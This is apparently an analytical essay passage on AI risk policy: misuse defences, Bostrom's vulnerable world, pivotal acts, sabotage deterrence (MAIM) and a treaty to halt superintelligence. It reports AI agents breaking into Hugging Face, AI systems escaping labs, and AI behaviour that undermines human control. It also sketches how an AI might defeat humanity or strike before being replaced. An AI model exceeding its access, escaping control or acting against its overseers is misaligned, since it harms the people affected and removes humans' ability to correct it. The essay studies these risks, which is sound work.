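The case supports keeping capable open-weight models available to defenders. It is weaker evidence for publishing every frontier model immediately, because the model that helped Hugging Face was some months behind the frontier. A developer could avoid much of the problem by enrolling hospitals, utilities and their security contractors before an emergency.

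### Defences outside the model

The filters that blocked Hugging Face had access to the code but not to the reason for studying it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had described this problem in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil. An email that tricks someone into opening a link can look exactly like an honest one, because the harmful part is the web page behind the link. The model that writes the email has no access to that page, so it could refuse all such emails only by refusing to write any emails.

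Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, where attackers use its output. For example, email scanners and lists of dangerous websites stop scams whether a person or a model wrote them. They would still test what models can do for attackers, but mainly to give defenders early warning. Toner's buffer, the period before others catch up, also begins with such a warning. Narayanan and Kapoor have since argued that policy should prioritise resilience over limits on access.

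Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context is sound, but it doesn't apply equally to every harm. They accept that a model should refuse to produce child sexual abuse images, which are harmful whatever the purpose, and that a closed service can look for suspicious patterns across hundreds of requests. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some measures belong in the model and others around it, and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor also judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws. That judgment is harder to defend now that a downloadable model can turn those flaws into working attacks.

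Resilience and limits on access can also support each other. Mozilla repaired its browser with a model that attackers could not yet use, so the limit on access gave it time to become more resilient.

Some of the most dependable computer defences are old. Anthropic advises organisations to require a second proof of identity at login, keep detailed logs and tighten the default settings on their networks, because these measures help even when a patch is late. Ordinary login settings stopped three of the attacks that the man in Zhuhai launched with DeepSeek. Backups help a hospital recover from an attack no matter which AI model the attacker used, if any.

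### Who pays for the repairs

AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to check and repair them. A developer that releases a strong hacking model therefore creates work for others. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* says that open-source maintainers have never been under more stress. When someone repairs free software, every company that uses it benefits, so each has a reason to let another pay for the repair.

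AI developers have begun to cover some of the cost. Anthropic uses six outside security firms to check its reports. OpenAI is working with the security company Trail of Bits, which assigned dozens of engineers to help maintainers. In the first week they found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Maintainers need this kind of help with the open-source backlog, but it depends on AI developers' goodwill. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of the costs of misuse because they profit from AI's beneficial uses, but say no legal tool makes them do so. Bernardi and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to contribute as well.

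### Where attackers keep the advantage

In some cases, neither money nor a few months' warning will be enough. Some old medical and industrial machines can't be updated and will keep their flaws until someone replaces them. A new virus could spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine. For these dangers, the relevant responses in Bernardi and colleagues' framework are avoidance and remedy, such as making dangerous materials harder to buy, disconnecting vulnerable machines from the internet and preparing hospitals for many patients.

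The case for keeping the ability itself out of downloadable models is also stronger here. If defenders need ten years, a six-month delay helps little. Filtering dangerous biology out of training data could gain more time, but only if the other capable developers did it too.

Toner doubts that society will cope if AI advances so quickly that several new dangers arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She is also much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that act against their operators. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

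## When a single unsafe system would be enough

A society can recover from fraud, hacking and probably even an engineered pandemic, and improve its defences afterwards, but it could not recover from an AI system that killed everyone or took control permanently. If one system could do that, a developer who learns to build a safe AI removes only the danger from its own systems, because somebody else can still build an unsafe one. dynomight calls this the second system problem.

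dynomight assumes that superhuman AI is dangerous by default but that careful people can make it safe. Even then, someone would have to make sure that nobody ever built an unsafe one. The obvious methods are regulation, secrecy, limits on hardware and worldwide surveillance. Knowing how to make an AI safe helps little with any of these, and dynomight suspects that preventing unsafe systems may be the harder part.

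### A world that ordinary policing cannot protect

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot uninvent a technology.

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not then have kept the secret for long. To persuade colleagues not to publish, he would have had to tell them why. If the government had closed every physics department, some of the expelled students would have guessed the reason.

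Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and stop people reliably enough to prevent nearly every serious crime.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
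- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over ten years. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

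Unlike the glass-and-battery bomb, AI could cause a disaster that nobody wants. The neighbour in dynomight's story is only careless, and a developer in a race may take a risk knowingly. Bostrom imagines that the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had found a 1% chance that testing it would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to be sure. They might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. In reality, Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk at three in a million, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a national security paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. They fear that officials in an AI race could tolerate a risk above 10%.

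As long as only a handful of organisations can train a frontier model, preventing such a gamble mainly requires agreement among those organisations and their governments. If training became cheap enough for thousands of people, prevention would also require policing.

Partial measures can do little against a black ball. Suppose that 1,000 people would use some weapon to destroy civilisation, and that nobody knows how many it would take, only that the number is between 1 and 1,000. If each doubling is equally likely, the number is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 500 and 1,000. Halving the number of such people to 500 would prevent the disaster only if more than 500 were needed. The chance of that is about one in ten, because there are about ten doublings between 1 and 1,000. Bostrom reasons similarly and estimates that such a halving would reduce the risk by 5% or 10%.

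He concludes that general protection would take policing that can stop individuals before they act, and a world authority that can compel states. To illustrate the policing, he describes everyone wearing a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software watches for suspicious activity, and officers can intervene. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that despots could use it against their opponents and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never lose power, and he doesn't say whether the protection would be worth it. Such a system would also take years to build, while a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

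dynomight also considers limiting the damage that one weapon can do. The most powerful American nuclear warhead causes heavy damage within 3 km. If Americans lived evenly spread across the continental United States, about 1,200 people would be inside that circle, compared with roughly 800,000 at Manhattan's density. An equivalent for AI is harder to imagine, because a superhuman opponent could adapt. If people divided themselves into isolated settlements to stop a virus, it might design one that birds carry.

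### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that such a powerful system is possible, that it could gain the upper hand before anyone responded, and that attack has the advantage over defence. People who doubt that safe AI could protect against unsafe AI usually also assume that making AI safe makes it less capable. The evidence for these assumptions is uneven.

Nobody has built a superhuman AI, so the evidence that one is possible and dangerous is indirect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. This shows that the worry is common among experts, but their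 answers were guesses about a technology that none of them had been able to study.

The blog post *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could still defeat humanity if they outnumbered people, controlled more resources and acted together. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents makes the idea of many copies acting together less speculative. But no one has found that those agents had a wider aim, and people discovered what they had done. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement of research priorities with contributors from 13 countries, reports that AI behaviour that undermines human control has become a major problem for safety testing. This tendency to evade control removes one reason for assuming that a system would never try to defeat everyone, but it does not prove that the system could succeed.

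Whether a system could pull ahead before others responded depends largely on whether AI can speed up AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine 10,000 copies of a program that does world-class research 100 times as fast as a person. They suggest that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into one year. A developer with a six-month lead would then make five years' worth of ordinary progress before its nearest rival began to speed up too. At today's pace, the same lead amounts to only six months of progress, and rivals keep catching up. Nobody knows whether a tenfold speed-up is realistic, since experiments also need chips and time.

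Biology currently favours attackers over defenders. In software, the balance varies by system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that frequently updated browsers such as Chrome can be fairly resilient, while power and water systems may go unpatched for years. Nobody can say much about the balance for weapons that only a superhuman AI could invent.

The evidence that safeguards reduce capability is also mixed. The most capable models come from companies that use many safeguards, so the reduction has not been large enough to put those companies behind. But refusals hampered Hugging Face's investigators, a small example of restricted defenders facing an unrestricted attacker.

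### If power spreads gradually

Some people reject the idea that a single system will suddenly get far ahead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who publish their work under the name AI as Normal Technology, argue that AI gains influence as companies, hospitals and armies adopt it, and that adoption takes years because people have to test it, pay for it and change how they work.

Intelligence also doesn't remove physical delays. A system with a brilliant plan for a new weapon or machine would need somebody to build factories, supply materials and run tests. Meanwhile, other developers would have systems nearly as good, and governments would still control the police and the electricity supply.

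If AI develops this way, the first system to rebel might well lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post, lists reasons why a system might act before it was strong enough. It might expect its developer to replace it within months and prefer a small chance of success to none. It might want something short of world domination, or overestimate its abilities. A failed attempt could do serious damage, but it would also warn people much more clearly than an argument does.

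A gradual change could still end badly, even if no machine seizes power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe companies and armies handing one decision after another to AI systems because rivals that do so are faster, until switching the systems off would wreck the economy. Another forum post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, considers a world in which many people own powerful AI systems that faithfully obey them. If some of those owners are vicious, one may order an attack before anyone else can. Aligning systems to obey their owners would not prevent this, because the system would be doing what its owner wanted.

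So far, the events of 2026 fit the gradual view better, because several developers remain within months of each other and people have noticed and investigated the known escapes. These events are weaker evidence about a time when AI does most of the research on its successors.

### A protective AI

If careful people build a safe superhuman AI before anyone builds an unsafe one, they could ask it to protect everyone. But dynomight explains that many methods of making an AI safe would make it a poor guardian. An AI without limits will outsmart a guardian with limited abilities, and an AI that acts on its own will beat a guardian that only follows orders. A guardian that only answers questions could not beat an independent agent at a video game, and one confined to an isolated computer can't stop another AI from stealing nuclear launch codes.

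So the guardian would need control of weapons, and perhaps permission to release protective viruses against an engineered plague. People could try to keep it safe in some other way, such as having a weaker AI supervise it or making its reasoning readable. But if those measures made it slower or less well informed, it could still lose to a later AI without them. dynomight sees three ways out:

1. The guardian stops anyone else from building a new AI, by any means necessary.
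2. The guardian was first, and its lead is so large that nobody ever catches up.
3. Safety turns out to cost nothing, so the most capable AI that anyone could build is also a safe one.

Leads now last months, so a permanent one would be a great change. Nobody has shown that making AI safe will require no sacrifice. That leaves the forcible option, which writers on AI safety call a "pivotal act". One reader commented under dynomight's post that this was the unspoken plan of every major AI laboratory. The reader gave no evidence, but if a laboratory's rivals believed the claim, that laboratory would have good reason to fear them.

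*Pivotal act intentions*, another forum post, argues that the plan would damage the team that adopted it. Its members would get along badly. If they ever had the power to act, they would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut them down or defend themselves, and might do something that made disaster more likely. The post does not rule out giving a different institution the job of stopping runaway AI. The case for striking first also depends on attack being easier than defence, as *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* points out. If people can build a reliable defence, they have less need to destroy other projects.

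### Many safe systems against a few unsafe ones

A less drastic hope is that many safe systems could check a few unsafe ones without any guardian having to rule. They could search for software flaws, watch for stolen computing power, and help design vaccines. The argument that AI could win by weight of numbers also supports this hope. If numbers decide the outcome, an unsafe system with a few hundred stolen chips would be at a large disadvantage against companies and governments that have millions.

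Outnumbering unsafe systems helps most when the outcome depends on total resources, as in a long struggle over computer networks, and much less when one successful attack is enough. If an unsafe AI releases a virus that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine, a thousand safe systems can only reduce the number of deaths. Defenders also have to obey laws, get permission from the owners of the systems they protect, and avoid causing accidents.

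It is also hard to know which systems are safe. If developers all use similar training methods, the defenders may share a fault with the system they are trying to stop. A thousand copies of one model are closer to one defender than to a thousand independent ones. Using safe systems for defense therefore works best if early unsafe systems are only about as capable as the safe ones, if the safe ones differ from each other, and if defenders have prepared in advance. Ordinary safeguards help somewhat with all three, because they keep unsafe systems fewer and weaker for longer.

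### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rival states may stop a reckless AI project by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would expect to suffer whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it, so it would have a reason to disable the project.

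It could escalate in steps:

1. Spy on the developer's staff and communications.
2. Covertly corrupt the training data, the weights or the chips, so that the model turns out badly.
3. Openly attack the data centre's computers, cooling or power supply through the internet.
4. Bomb the data centre or its power plant.
5. Threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

A project could try to hide underground, but the three expect an underground site to take three to five times as long to build and to push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. If both sides know that they can disable each other's projects, neither gains much by racing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement and says the threat of attack might be enough, because countries would police themselves to avoid provoking one.

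The main objection is that each side has to know when to attack. Useful commercial research and a dangerous project may look alike, since both use large data centres and AI to help improve AI. A state may act too late if it waits for proof, or start a war if it attacks on suspicion. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend agreeing on the escalation steps in advance, inspecting one another's facilities and building data centres far from cities. Those measures require a lot of cooperation between states that are threatening each other.

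Deterrence works only if the target can be found and its owner cares about losing it. In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. They say MAIM requires keeping dangerous capabilities in the hands of rational actors, so they want strict controls on AI chips. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. If a small group could eventually train a dangerous system on ordinary computers, threatening to bomb data centres would not stop them.

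### A worldwide halt

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China had to pause, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

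Their draft agreement therefore puts a council led by the two countries in charge of a wider coalition. It limits training runs by their number of operations. It also forbids keeping more computing power outside a monitored building than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The right-hand column below shows how long 16 such chips would take at 40% of their top speed.

| Operations in the training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
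|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than 5 years |

These limits are much stricter than current law. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, so the agreement would have banned its training. It would not ban the use of existing models.

To verify the limits, the coalition would first have to find the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them. At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to large installations to check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some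 of this checking.

Counting chips would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After three years of this 27-fold reduction, 16 chips could do in about two months what takes them five years now. Sudden advances are a bigger problem because a single one can bring years of progress, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth. The draft would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier.

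They argue that inspectors could enforce this because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers, and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) develops this part of the plan. Research on how to train a model across many scattered computers, for example, might have to be banned because it would undermine the monitoring of chips. The paper leaves open where to draw the line on forbidden research, which is likely to be among the hardest things to negotiate.

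Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object that armies want exactly the abilities that a halt would forbid, and that each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. Without verification, they say, a treaty could not be enforced. Scher and colleagues agree that verification is necessary and designed their treaty around it. They also accept that coalition members might have to disrupt a project that defied economic sanctions. The two proposals therefore overlap, since the treaty relies on force as a last resort and the sabotage plan works better with inspections.

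A more serious difficulty is how much power the treaty would give governments. They would track chips and researchers and decide which ideas people may study, and a despot could abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Readers who doubt that superintelligence is near will find this unconvincing, since the treaty would have certain drawbacks and only uncertain benefits. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and propose starting with small steps that build confidence.

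### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China may have taken one such step in September 2026. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the Americans call the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese call it the AI Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

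These commitments only require the two governments to talk. In the wording that ChinaTechNews quotes, neither government agrees to limit training, restrict open weights, admit inspectors or stop a dangerous project, and "incident" is not defined. A country could build a system, however dangerous, without breaking the agreement if it kept attending meetings and answering calls.

On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead. The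 two presidents were due to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen later that month.

The channel could still be useful. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Shared testing methods would also make a later agreement easier to write, because both sides would have some idea how to measure what they were limiting. Scientists from the two countries already cooperate more closely than their governments do. Researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei all contributed to the statement by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, which says that coalitions usually deal with AI risks better than single companies or countries can.

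### What safeguards still do if the argument is right

Even if one unsafe system would be enough, and none of these answers is ready, safeguards can still make that system less likely in any given year. Only a few organisations might build it first, and most of them already use some safeguards, so better containment and monitoring there would directly reduce the danger. Better security would also make it harder for a more reckless group to steal their model weights.

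Other developers can use safety research too. dynomight's neighbour is careless, and a careless person may well use a safe method if it is cheap, public and already part of the standard tools. Publishing such methods would not stop somebody who wanted an unsafe system, but it could mean fewer people build one by mistake.

The value of lowering the yearly risk depends on how long the danger lasts. If the chance of an unrecoverable disaster is 2% a year, the world has a 67% chance of surviving 20 years. Halving the yearly risk raises that to 82%. Over 500 years, however, the chance of survival is below 1% in both cases. No safeguard that merely lowers the yearly risk can protect the world permanently, so the sceptic is right about the long run unless something else changes.

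The extra time is valuable if people use it to reduce the danger or shorten how long it lasts. They could work out how to align much more capable systems, build chips that inspectors can verify, or negotiate limits that both the United States and China would accept. Bostrom, who thinks some dangers could last indefinitely, still recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, because the order in which they arrive can determine whether a civilisation survives.
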